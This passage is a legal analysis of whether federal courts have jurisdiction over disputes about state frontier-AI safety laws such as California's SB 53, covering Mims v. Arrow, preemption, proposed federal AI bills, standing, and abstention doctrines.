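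Holmes saw little point in distinguishing rights from causes of action. He thought lawyers should look at law as a "bad man" would, caring only about what a court will make him do, and to such a man a right that nobody can enforce is hardly law at all. That view led naturally to a test based only on the power to sue. But since the 1970s the Supreme Court has treated rights and causes of action separately, so in Mulligan's view the Holmes test rests on a theory that the Court has abandoned.

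Mulligan counts five passages in *Mims* that mention both the cause of action and the substantive law, and treats "rules of decision" as another name for rights. Ginsburg quotes Holmes twice, and each time adds that federal law also supplies the governing rules. Mulligan concludes that the Court replaced the Holmes test with one that considers rights as well as the cause of action, and that the new test better describes what judges had already been doing. The article sorts the cases as follows.

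| Who creates the cause of action | Whose law decides the claim | Does § 1331 apply? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | State | No | An ordinary contract claim |
| State | Federal | Sometimes | *Smith*, *Grable* |
| Federal | Federal, on a matter of substance | Yes | *Mims* |
| Federal | Federal, but only on a matter of procedure | No | A § 1983 suit based on a federal choice-of-law rule |
| Federal | State, because Congress requires it | No | *Shoshone* |
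| Federal | State, because federal judges choose to borrow it | Yes | Injuries on some federal land, such as military bases |

The best evidence for this scheme comes from suits under the Miller Act. A subcontractor cannot put a lien on a federal building, so the Act lets unpaid subcontractors sue on a bond that the main contractor has to post. Until 1974 the courts decided these suits under state contract law and did not rely on § 1331. That year the Supreme Court described the subcontractors' rights as federal, and many lower courts then began to accept § 1331 jurisdiction. The Holmes test cannot explain this shift, because the cause of action was federal throughout and only the courts' view of whose law decided the claim had changed.

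Still, subcontractors did not need § 1331 to get into federal court, because Miller Act suits are formally brought in the name of the United States. Injury claims against the federal government, another of Mulligan's groups, did not need it either, because they have their own jurisdictional statute. Judges therefore had little reason to think hard about § 1331 in either kind of case.

Some of the cases Mulligan places alongside *Shoshone* can also be explained more simply. State law created the claims, so Holmes's test would have sent them to state court. In *Gully v. First National Bank* (1936), a Mississippi tax collector sued a bank over unpaid state taxes. A federal statute allowed states to tax national banks, but the collector's claim rested on a contract under Mississippi law. In *Jackson Transit Authority v. Local Division 1285* (1982), a union sued a city's bus operator for breaking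 labour agreements that federal funding law had required. The Court held that Congress meant state law to govern those contracts and had not made the union's claims federal.

### Reasons to read *Mims* more modestly

Mulligan admits that one could read *Mims* as an ordinary application of the Holmes test, and that seems the better reading. Ginsburg quoted Holmes twice and wrote that there was "no serious debate" that a federally created claim is generally a "sufficient condition for federal-question jurisdiction", which implies that the plaintiff does not generally need to prove anything more.

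Thirteen months later, Chief Justice Roberts (2013) restated the law for another unanimous Court in *Gunn v. Minton*. He wrote that a case arises under federal law "[m]ost directly" when federal law creates the cause of action, and that this test has "only extremely rare exceptions", citing *Shoshone* as an example. He did not also require that federal law supply the rules of decision, and he did not cite *Mims*, which would be surprising if the Court had just replaced a century-old test.

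In *Argument preview*, written before the *Gunn* argument, Mann took the same view of how the two cases fit together. *Mims* concerned when a federal cause of action arises under federal law, which was the easy question because the answer is "almost always". *Gunn* raised the harder question of when a cause of action created by state law does.

Mulligan (2022), in *28 U.S.C. § 1331 Jurisdiction in the Roberts Court*, replies that *Gunn* is part of the same trend. The article finds that the Court paid attention to federal rights in six decisions between 2006 and 2017, and suggests that it was moving "quietly" and perhaps not entirely on purpose. One of the six is *Merrill Lynch v. Manning* (2016). Shareholders had sued under state law over a kind of short selling, and their complaint mentioned a federal regulation. The justices refused to make jurisdiction depend only on which law created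 the cause of action.

That refusal helps plaintiffs whose cause of action comes from state law, because it means that a federal issue inside a state claim can sometimes be enough for federal jurisdiction, as in *Grable*. It does not imply that a plaintiff with a federal cause of action must meet a second requirement. Even Mulligan's version of the law therefore mostly favors a developer, since a plaintiff whose whole case is that federal law protects it should satisfy a test that gives weight to federal rights.

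### Is an injunction suit a "private right of action"?

A "private right of action" usually means a right to sue that a statute gives to private parties. A developer that sues the attorney general over SB 53 without relying on § 1983 does not have one in that sense. Under *Armstrong*, its right to sue comes from the practice of courts of equity, not from the Supremacy Clause.

"Private right of action" can also be read broadly enough to cover the developer's suit. The developer is a private party with a recognised right to bring this kind of suit, and Ginsburg used "right of action", "claim" and "cause of action" more or less interchangeably. The harder question is whether *federal* law creates the right. It does if the *Armstrong* remedy is federal common law, as Dorf argues, but the answer is less clear if the remedy comes from an older body of equity that was not the law of any particular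 government. *Mims* does not resolve this question, because Congress had expressly created the robocall claim.

### Does a preempting statute supply the "rules of decision"?

On the second half of the Mims test, a state might argue that a preemption clause supplies no rule about anyone's conduct. The robocall statute regulated what Arrow could do. A clause that displaces SB 53 requires a judge to disregard that law, which looks more like an instruction about which law to apply.

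*Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) provides most of the answer. A 1992 federal statute barred states from authorising sports gambling. When New Jersey repealed parts of its gambling ban for casinos and racetracks, the association and four professional leagues sued. One of their arguments was that the federal statute preempted New Jersey's law.

The Supreme Court disagreed and struck the provision down. Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not tell a state legislature what laws to pass, and the Court treated a ban on authorising gambling as such an order. The ban was also "not a preemption provision", in words quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, because nobody could read it as regulating private actors. It neither gave anyone a federal right to run a betting business nor forbade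 anyone to run one. The Congressional Research Service (2018) likewise summarises the Court's reasoning as requiring that a federal law regulate private actors, rather than give orders to state governments, if it is to displace state law.

The wording of a clause does not settle whether it gives private parties a federal right. The airline statute in *Morales* says that no state may enforce a law relating to an airline's prices, which sounds like an order to states. But the Court explained in *Murphy* that the clause gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares, subject only to federal limits.

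Suppose Congress provided that no state may require a safety audit of an AI developer that holds a federal certificate. Although the clause is addressed to states, a court would probably read it as giving certified developers a right to operate without state audits. In a suit against Illinois's attorney general, that right would decide who won. The judge would have to read the Illinois act to learn what it requires, but whether the audit duty survives would be a question of federal law. In *Shoshone*, by contrast, local custom might have settled the whole dispute.

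A clause that forbade states to "authorise" the release of uncertified models, but set no rule for developers, would repeat the mistake in the gambling statute struck down in *Murphy*. A developer that relied on the clause would probably lose on the merits, not for lack of jurisdiction. The leagues in *Murphy* also lost on the merits, after suing in federal court under an express right to sue that Congress had given them.

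So a valid preemption provision probably supplies the rules of decision. The main authority against that view is *Chapman v. Houston Welfare Rights Organization* (1979), in which the Supreme Court said that the Supremacy Clause is not itself a source of federal rights. Mulligan cites the case for the proposition that suits to enforce the clause do not arise under § 1331, even when Congress has supplied a cause of action. If that were right, it would threaten every preemption suit a developer might bring.

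But *Chapman* was not a § 1331 case, as Mulligan's footnote on it shows. The plaintiffs argued that state welfare rules conflicted with the federal Social Security Act, and they relied on § 1343, a narrower statute for civil-rights cases. They had reason not to use § 1331, which until 1980 covered only disputes over more than $10,000 and so excluded most disputes about welfare payments. Congress removed the minimum that year, and three years later *Shaw* confirmed that § 1331 covers a suit to stop state officials from enforcing a preempted law.

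Mulligan also cites *Virgin v. County of San Luis Obispo* (2000), in which the Ninth Circuit found no § 1331 jurisdiction over a claim brought directly under the Supremacy Clause. A developer challenging SB 53 should therefore base its complaint on the specific federal statute that displaces the state duty, and mention the clause only to explain why that statute prevails.

### Does *Mims* close the door to injunction suits?

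If a judge decided that an injunction suit fails the first half of the formula, the state would still need to show that this defeats federal jurisdiction. *Mims* does not hold that it does, because under the opinion's wording a claim arises under federal law *when*, rather than *only when*, the two conditions are met.

Ginsburg made this explicit for one group of cases. In a footnote to the formula, she cited *Grable* and explained that a claim may arise under federal law even if state law creates the right of action, as long as the claim requires a court to resolve significant federal issues. A plaintiff in *Grable*'s position fails the first half of the formula but can still get into federal court.

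In *Mims*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Verizon Maryland* as its first example of the principle that § 1331 jurisdiction lasts until Congress withdraws it. It also quoted that case's holding that federal trial courts could review a state agency's order "for compliance with federal law". *Verizon Maryland* was a preemption suit against state officials, and the Court upheld jurisdiction there without deciding whether the federal statute gave Verizon a cause of action. It would be very odd for the Court to rely on that decision in *Mims* while requiring such a cause of action without saying so.

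An older case, *Bell v. Hood* (1946), leads to the same conclusion. The plaintiffs alleged that FBI agents had illegally arrested them and searched their property, and they sued for damages directly under the Constitution. The Supreme Court had never decided whether anyone could bring such a claim, but it held that the trial court had jurisdiction because a court needs jurisdiction to decide whether a cause of action exists. Mulligan notes that the Court has regularly followed *Bell*, including in 2006 and 2017. If a plaintiff can establish jurisdiction before anyone knows whether the cause of action exists, § 1331 cannot always require a federal private right of action.

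The state's best reply is that these are inferences from footnotes and citations, and that *Mims* never mentions *Shaw* or *Ex parte Young*. Both points are true, but the omission weakens the state's position more than the developer's, because a robocall case does not overrule *Shaw* by failing to mention it.

### The formula applied to four suits

The table uses SB 53 for the first three suits and an imaginary federal AI act for the fourth.

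| Suit | Federal private right of action? | Federal rules of decision? | Does § 1331 apply? | What remains arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney general sues a developer for penalties | No | No, because preemption is only a defence | No | A claim that the developer broke a federal standard it had opted into |
| A developer sues to stop enforcement, arguing preemption | Unclear | Probably | Yes, under *Shaw* | Whether the suit meets the formula, though it does not have to |
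| A developer sues under § 1983 | Yes | Yes for the First Amendment; for preemption, only if a federal statute gives the developer a right | Yes | Whether the lack of a right defeats jurisdiction or only the claim |
| An injured person sues a developer under a federal AI act | Yes, if the act grants one | Yes, if the act sets the standard | Yes, and state courts can hear it too | An act that uses state law as its standard |

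The penalty suit stays in state court under the Holmes test, the Mims test and Mulligan's scheme. The developer might argue that the preempting federal law is the rule that will decide the case, but the Mims test also requires federal law to create the right to sue, and the attorney general's right to sue comes from California law. If the developer has opted into a federal incident-reporting standard, *Grable* governs the dispute, and the state still has the better argument.

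A federal court can hear the injunction suit. A cautious developer would not tell the judge that its suit "satisfies *Mims*", because that invites an unnecessary argument about where equitable remedies come from. *Shaw* and *Verizon Maryland* are closer to the facts and do not depend on how that argument is resolved.

A § 1983 suit challenging the duty to publish a safety framework under the First Amendment meets the *Mims* test, because Congress created the cause of action and the Constitution supplies the rule of decision. A preemption claim is less certain to qualify, because the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Medina* that federal statutes create individual rights enforceable under § 1983 only in "atypical" cases.

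If a court found no such right, then under *Bell* it would still have jurisdiction, but the developer would lose on the merits. Under Mulligan's scheme, the court might instead treat the preemption clause as a procedural rule and conclude that it lacked jurisdiction, which would leave the developer free to try a state court. *Bell* is the safer guide because the Supreme Court has applied it so often. The question matters much less if the complaint also contains a First Amendment claim or a request for an equitable injunction, because either would keep the case in federal court.

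A private suit under a federal act would closely resemble *Mims*. If Congress required developers to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours and let anyone hurt by a late report sue for damages, federal law would create the claim and set the deadline. Under *Mims*, victims could sue in federal court even if the act said that they "may" sue in state court.

The result could differ if Congress let victims sue but left the standard to the states, for instance by allowing damages for any breach of the frontier statute in force where the victim lives. A claim against a developer in Chicago might then depend entirely on what "independent audit" means under Illinois law. *Shoshone* suggests that such a suit would not arise under federal law for the purposes of § 1331, even though a federal act authorised it. The victim could answer that Congress had adopted the Illinois rule as federal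 law, and no decision clearly settles how a court should determine whether it had.

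## How a federal AI statute could change the forum

Congress could preempt every duty in SB 53 and still leave California's penalty suits in state court, because a preemption clause only gives the developer a better defence. To change the forum, Congress has to specify who may sue, in which court, or when a defendant may remove the case to federal court.

The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It contains several clauses of this kind, but none covers a state's suit under its own frontier statute.

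### What each kind of clause does

**A bare preemption clause** only forbids states from enforcing certain laws. It leaves the attorney general's penalty suit in state court and the developer's suit for an injunction in federal court.

**A private right of action** helps only the people who receive it. A right for people injured by a model, like the one in *Mims*, would not change which court hears the attorney general's suit. Congress could instead let developers sue state officials who enforce a displaced law, which would end any argument about the source of the equitable remedy. The FRONTIER Act gives developers a similar right against the federal government but not against state officials. A developer could sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., if a federal official restricted a model over an imminent catastrophic risk without following the bill's emergency procedure.

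**An exclusive federal cause of action** can bring a state's suit into federal court through complete preemption, but only if it replaces the state's claim. The Supreme Court rejected complete preemption in *Franchise Tax Board* because ERISA lists who may sue under it, and state tax agencies are not on the list. So if a federal AI act let only the US attorney general sue, California's suit under SB 53 would probably not be removable, even if the act's text described the federal action as "exclusive".

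The FRONTIER Act's only exclusive cause of action is against the licensed auditors who would assess the largest developers. People seriously injured in a catastrophe, or the representatives of those killed, could sue an auditor for wilful misconduct, but only in federal court. Auditors would be immune from other claims for losses caused by a catastrophe. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law on emergency medical products, which has a similar exclusive action. During the Covid-19 pandemic, nursing homes cited that law to remove families' suits over residents' deaths to federal court. In *Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings* (2021), the Third Circuit sent two such cases back to state court because the families had alleged negligence and the exclusive action covered only wilful misconduct. An SB 53 suit against a developer would be even further outside the FRONTIER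 Act's exclusive action, which covers only claims against auditors.

The auditor clause also uses state law as the main rule of decision, much like the statute in *Shoshone*, the mining case. That similarity should not matter here, because Congress would be giving the federal trial court jurisdiction directly by requiring plaintiffs to file there. Plaintiffs would not have to rely on § 1331.

**Exclusive federal jurisdiction** keeps claims under a federal act out of state court without bringing state-law claims into federal court. In *Merrill Lynch v. Manning*, the shareholders kept their state-law case in state court even though federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over suits to enforce the Securities Exchange Act. A state judge could likewise decide a preemption defence based on an act that only federal courts may enforce.

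**A special removal clause** would help a developer most directly. Congress could let a defendant remove to federal court any state enforcement action in which it pleads the federal act as a defence. Article III permits this, and the federal-officer statute already works similarly. Congress would also need to allow appeals from remand orders if it wanted higher courts to correct mistaken ones.

The FRONTIER Act has no removal clause. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate …*, has one for the Federal Trade Commission. A state attorney general could enforce the draft's duty of care for chatbots in state or federal court, and the Commission could intervene and remove the case. The developer could remove it without a special clause, because the general removal rules cover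 a suit under a federal duty.

**A clause letting states enforce the federal standard** would send a state attorney general's suits for federal penalties to federal court, even if the bill does not name a court. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1355, only federal trial courts can hear suits for penalties "incurred under any Act of Congress", unless Congress provides otherwise.

**A savings clause** preserves some state laws. It mostly affects who wins, although it can also weaken an argument for complete preemption by showing that Congress meant state claims to continue. It may preserve less than its wording suggests. The federal car-safety law in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000) provided that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still held that federal law preempted a suit over a missing airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers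 choose among safety devices.

**A bar on equitable suits** would hurt developers most. If Congress forbade injunctions against state officials under the act, a developer would usually have to wait for the state to sue for penalties, then plead preemption in state court. The FRONTIER Act contains a temporary bar on review, but it protects federal orders. Courts could not review a provisional emergency order against a model until the Commerce Secretary made it final, unless the challenger claimed that the act or the Secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. This bar would not affect a suit against California's attorney general over SB 53.

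### The FRONTIER Act

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. These areas cover most of what the three frontier statutes require. The clause would protect every company that builds or owns an AI model, while many of the federal duties would apply only to large developers. To count as large, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

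The word "new" could cause years of litigation. California might argue that it means obligations created after the federal act, so SB 53 would survive. A developer would reply that the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and that "new" means additional to the federal duties. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the sponsors' aim as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. That aim supports the developer because a patchwork already exists. A court would give a press release little weight, but the developer's reading also fits the text better.

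Even on that reading, parts of the state laws might survive. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a ban on state pesticide labelling rules "in addition to or different from" federal ones did not displace state rules that matched the federal ones. California could therefore argue that a duty identical to a federal one is not "new". SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, a duty that does not clearly concern disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Its protections for employees who report dangers do not fit easily into those three areas either.

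The US attorney general could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. State attorneys general who opt in to receive federal incident reports could sue for the same penalties. They would have to notify federal officials, and their cases would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. The bill does not name a court for these suits, so claims for penalties would go to federal court under § 1355. A state that sought only an injunction under the federal act could probably file in its own courts, but the developer could remove the case.

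If California sued under SB 53 instead, the developer might argue for complete preemption. Its argument would be stronger than the oil companies' in the climate cases, because an attorney general who had opted in could have brought a federal claim over the same missing report. But the bill uses the words "exclusive Federal cause of action" only for suits against auditors, which suggests that the drafters did not intend suits against developers to be exclusively federal. A statute can completely preempt state claims without the word "exclusive", as the banking statute in *Beneficial* did, but a remand still looks more likely.

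A developer could sue in federal court to stop enforcement of SB 53. The federal bill does not forbid such suits or let a federal agency decide which state laws the bill displaces, so California would lack its best argument under *Armstrong*. The developer would also have a good chance of winning a preliminary injunction against the publication and incident-reporting duties if the judge accepted the developer's reading of "new".

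### The June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft but did not introduce. The draft, which Roll Call reported in June, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

It is hard to predict how a judge would read that phrase. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute. He expects courts to look at a law's practical effect, so a law might be preempted if a company could comply only by changing how it trains models. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock overlooks the word "model". Most state AI laws regulate finished systems such as chatbots and hiring tools, and companies can comply without retraining anything.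 That is a strong answer on the draft's overall reach, but it does not protect SB 53, which regulates model developers.

The sponsors expected the draft to preempt more than frontier-safety laws. A question-and-answer document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging, among the statutes the draft would preempt, along with part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content.

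DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three frontier statutes. California could still have argued that parts of SB 53 survived, because the draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment and preserved state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, and some of the incidents developers must report happen after deployment. In a penalty suit, a state judge would have decided whether those duties survived.

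According to DLA Piper, the draft would have let the US attorney general, and in some circumstances state attorneys general, sue for penalties under its own transparency and audit rules. Those suits would have gone to federal court under § 1355 unless the final text provided otherwise. A developer could also have asked a federal court for an injunction against SB 53, but an injunction based on the draft's three-year bar on enforcement should have ended when the bar did. It is less clear whether California could then have sought penalties for violations during those three years, because the bar may not have excused them permanently.

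### Senator Blackburn's draft

Title VII of Blackburn's draft would make developers liable for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties or dangerous defects. Section 731 lets the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue "in a district court of the United States". They could seek damages and injunctions, but only the US attorney general could obtain civil penalties. Because the section provides that they "may" rather than must sue in federal court, state courts could probably hear damages claims too, under the reasoning in *Mims*. A developer could remove such a case to federal court. The draft also forbids contract terms that rule out a particular forum for these claims.

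Section 734 displaces state law "only where State law conflicts" with Title VII. A duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product does not conflict with a duty to publish a safety framework, so § 734 would not displace SB 53. The attorney general's penalty suit would stay in state court. A federal court could hear a developer's suit for an injunction based on § 734, but the developer would probably lose. The draft's general provisions include a separate preemption provision, § 1701, so § 734 would not necessarily settle the matter.

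| | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft | Blackburn draft, Title VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Bars "new substantive obligations" in three areas | Bars laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Only where state law conflicts |
| Who may sue developers | US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | US attorney general; state attorneys general in some circumstances | Both, plus individuals and classes |
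| Court for those suits | Federal court for penalties | Federal court for penalties, unless the final text differed | Federal court, and probably state courts for damages |
| Penalty suit under SB 53 | State court, with a good defence to most of it | State court, with a defence that may not cover duties triggered by deployment | State court, with a weak defence |
| Developer's injunction suit | Federal court, with a good chance of success | Federal court, with a fair chance for three years | Federal court, with little chance of success |

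### A minimum standard instead of a ban

Two proposals from November 2026 would leave states more room to regulate. Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would both keep stronger state laws in force. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling it "a floor – not a ceiling". The sponsors had not yet published the bill's text, so nobody could tell which courts would hear disputes under it.

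What a developer must prove to defeat a state reporting rule depends on whether Congress has banned such rules or only set a floor. Suppose federal law requires an incident report within 72 hours and Illinois shortens its own deadline to 48. If Congress has banned state reporting rules, the developer only has to show that the Illinois law is one. If Congress has set a floor, the developer has to show that the Illinois law conflicts with federal law, which it can't do because a report filed within 48 hours meets both deadlines. California's 15-day limit would probably survive too, unless Congress had expressly displaced weaker state rules, because a developer could comply with both laws by sending the state a copy of its federal report.

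*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows how hard it can be to prove that state law conflicts with federal law. A Vermont musician lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and a jury found the warning on its label inadequate. The manufacturer argued that federal regulators had approved the label, but the Supreme Court upheld the verdict because the company could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law. *Geier* remains the developer's best counterexample, but to rely on it, the developer would need evidence that Congress or a federal agency had deliberately left developers a choice that the state was taking away.

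Federal courts could hear a preemption challenge whether the federal statute banned state AI laws or only set a floor that states could exceed, because *Verizon Maryland* lets them hear even weak preemption claims. But under a floor, a developer challenging a stronger state law would be unlikely to get a preliminary injunction on preemption grounds and would do better to rely on the First Amendment.

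### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action as of September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

The change of control that month probably makes a floor more likely than a ban. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper, and Trahan has since moved towards preserving stronger state laws. But a bill still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump asked for a preemptive statute in his 2025 order. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different approach by senators, a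 September draft that combined a duty of care and a federal power to block models with an override of state AI laws.

### The same penalty suit under two federal acts

The earlier $3 million suit under SB 53 was over missing risk summaries, a late incident report and a skipped safety review. For this example, we assume the developer reported the incident 20 days after discovering it.

One hypothetical federal act only forbids states to enforce laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure and incident reporting. A second creates a federal penalty action for failures to disclose or report, lets state attorneys general bring it, and makes it the exclusive remedy for those failures. Like the FRONTIER Act, the second act sets a 72-hour deadline and a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of delay.

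| | Bare preemption clause | Exclusive federal cause of action |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removes | The federal judge remands the case and may award the state its fees | The federal judge keeps the case |
| Missing risk summaries | The state judge should dismiss the claim | The claim continues under the federal act |
| Late incident report | The state judge should dismiss the claim | The claim continues, with a maximum penalty of $17 million |
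| Skipped safety review | The state judge decides whether the clause covers it; if not, the developer may owe up to $1 million | The state-law claim normally stays with the federal ones |

Under the exclusive cause of action, the developer gets a federal judge but loses its preemption defence to the first two claims, because the federal act replaces its state-law liability with federal liability. The developer could owe far more for the late report than under SB 53, because the federal deadline would have passed on day 3, making the report 17 days late. The attorney general could still return to state court by dropping both federal claims and pursuing only the claim over the skipped review, as *Royal Canin* allows.

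A developer that could sue first would usually prefer the bare clause. It could ask a federal judge to stop California from enforcing the disclosure and reporting duties, and if it won, it would owe no penalties for breaching them while the injunction stood.

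## When a federal court must wait or decline

Even if § 1331 covers a developer's suit against the attorney general, the suit can fail before the judge reaches preemption. The state may object that nobody has threatened the developer or that the developer has sued someone who is immune. If a state case is under way, the state will also ask the federal judge to abstain.

### A credible threat of enforcement

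Article III limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must show standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would relieve. In a suit filed before anyone has enforced the law, ripeness usually requires the same showing.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). In 2010 an anti-abortion group accused an Ohio congressman, Steve Driehaus, of having voted for "taxpayer-funded abortion". Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission under an Ohio law that made some false campaign statements a crime, and a panel voted two to one that there was probable cause. He then lost the election and withdrew the complaint. The group continued its federal suit against the law because it wanted to say similar things about other politicians, but the lower courts thought the threat of enforcement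 had passed.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A plaintiff can sue early if it intends to do something "arguably affected with a constitutional interest", the statute arguably forbids that conduct, and there is a credible threat of enforcement. The threat was credible because Ohio had already acted against the same speech, the commission handled 20 to 80 such complaints a year, and the state had not disavowed future enforcement. The appeals court had reasoned that a group that insisted it was telling the truth had little to fear from a law against lying, but the justices said a plaintiff does not have to "confess that he will in fact violate that law". A developer could therefore maintain that its risk summaries satisfy SB 53 and still sue, if the attorney general might plausibly disagree.

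### A developer that already publishes its framework

Suppose a developer published a safety framework before SB 53 existed, still publishes one, and has never heard from the attorney general. It now asks a federal court to block the law's publication requirement.

The lack of a warning is the smaller problem. When xAI challenged AB 2013, California's training-data law, the judge found that the company had standing, partly because the state had declined to disavow enforcement. The Ninth Circuit treats such a refusal as enough for a credible threat, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In New York, a developer could cite *Hedges v. Obama* (2013), in which the Second Circuit said that courts generally presume the government will enforce a recent statute. A cautious developer would still ask the attorney general in writing before suing whether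 the office would seek penalties for a specified omission, since a refusal to answer would be useful evidence.

The developer's own conduct causes more difficulty. Under *MedImmune*, a developer can obey the law while it sues, but only if it obeys because of the threat of penalties. If it would publish the same framework anyway, an injunction would change nothing. It should identify something it would do differently, such as leaving out an assessment or ending its quarterly summaries to the state, and support this with a sworn statement. The groups in the Ohio case described the specific statements they planned to make.

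A plaintiff also needs standing for each claim, so an injury from the publication duty would not let the developer challenge the incident-reporting duty. The "constitutional interest" wording suits a First Amendment claim better than a preemption claim based on a federal statute. For preemption, it would help the developer to add evidence of compliance costs. The Supreme Court noted that booksellers in an earlier case had shown they would have to take costly measures to avoid prosecution.

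A company can have standing and still have a weak claim. PPC Land reports that the judge in xAI's case found its Takings Clause argument too abstract, because the company had to show that the information it would disclose was a trade secret. By July, xAI's appeal had drawn outside briefs. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes one that supports transparency. Federal courts must check standing at every stage, so the Ninth Circuit could still revisit whether xAI has it.

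An official demand for documents can sometimes count as the injury a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general had ordered an anti-abortion charity to produce 28 categories of documents, including the names and employers of many donors. The lower courts held that the charity had no injury until a state judge enforced the demand. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the demand itself discouraged donors. That reasoning depends on freedom of association, so it would not obviously cover a demand for a developer's test results. Such a demand would still help show that the attorney general was considering a penalty suit.

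An attorney general can try to avoid a federal ruling by promising not to enforce the duty. A promise made before the developer sues may defeat standing, but a later one has to meet a stricter test. New Jersey's attorney general offered to narrow his demand the day before an appeal hearing but reserved the right to ask for more, and the Supreme Court held that the dispute was still live.

Ripeness is a separate question for duties that have not begun. In the Ohio case, the justices asked whether the dispute was "purely legal" and whether delay would cause hardship. A challenge to the whole Illinois audit duty could meet both conditions before 2028 if the developer already had to hire auditors and change its records. A challenge to New York reporting rules that the state has not yet written probably could not meet them.

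### Whom the developer can sue

An *Ex parte Young* suit avoids the state's immunity only if the defendant is an official who can enforce the challenged duty. The Supreme Court's *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021) shows how a legislature can exploit that requirement. Texas had left enforcement of its abortion ban mainly to private citizens, so the providers challenging it sued almost every kind of person who might have a part in enforcing it.

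| Defendant in Texas | Result | Nearest equivalent under a frontier statute |
|---|---|---|
| A state judge and a court clerk | Dismissed | The judge and clerk who would handle an employee's retaliation suit |
| The attorney general | Dismissed, because the providers identified no power to enforce the law | The attorney general, who is a proper defendant because the office can sue for penalties |
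| Four officials with licensing powers | The suit could continue | The New York and Illinois agency heads, over daily fines |
| A private opponent of abortion | Dismissed, because he swore that he did not intend to sue | An engineer who has not threatened to sue |

Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that judges and clerks are neutral and that the usual remedy for a judge's mistake is an appeal. Even if the attorney general had some power under the law, an order against that office could not bind every private person who might sue, because a court may not "enjoin the world at large".

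The claim against the licensing officials also failed. Eight justices let it continue because they read Texas law as allowing those officials to enforce the ban, but in 2022 the Texas Supreme Court held that the officials had no such power. State courts have the final word on what state law means, including who can enforce it.

An injunction against the attorney general would also not stop employees' retaliation suits in California and Illinois. Suing the employee first would not work well either. Section 1983 covers people who exercise state power, and a former engineer does not. A request for a declaration would fail under *Skelly Oil* because the engineer's threatened claim arises under state law.

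This gap is small today because few employees can sue and most of the duties don't concern retaliation. It would grow if a state let any resident collect damages for a missing incident report and took that power away from its attorney general, because developers would then have no obvious official to sue.

### When a state penalty suit is already under way

A federal court with jurisdiction must normally decide the case, even if a state court is considering the same question. *Younger v. Harris* (1971) created an exception. California had charged John Harris with distributing leaflets in breach of a law against advocating political violence, and he asked a federal court to stop the prosecution. The Supreme Court held that he should raise his constitutional objections in the state case. This doctrine, called *Younger* abstention, covers requests for declarations as well as injunctions.

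Some courts applied the rule to almost any state proceeding of public importance until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Sprint Communications, Inc. v. Jacobs* (2013). Sprint had stopped paying an Iowa telephone company for certain internet calls, arguing that federal law preempted state regulation of them. Iowa's utilities board ruled against Sprint, which challenged the ruling in federal court and filed a second case in state court as a precaution. The federal trial judge abstained.

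The justices unanimously reversed and limited *Younger* to state criminal prosecutions, civil enforcement proceedings that resemble them, and orders that protect a state court's own work, such as contempt orders. The Iowa case fit none of these categories because Sprint itself had started it, and the board was settling a dispute between two companies, not punishing anyone.

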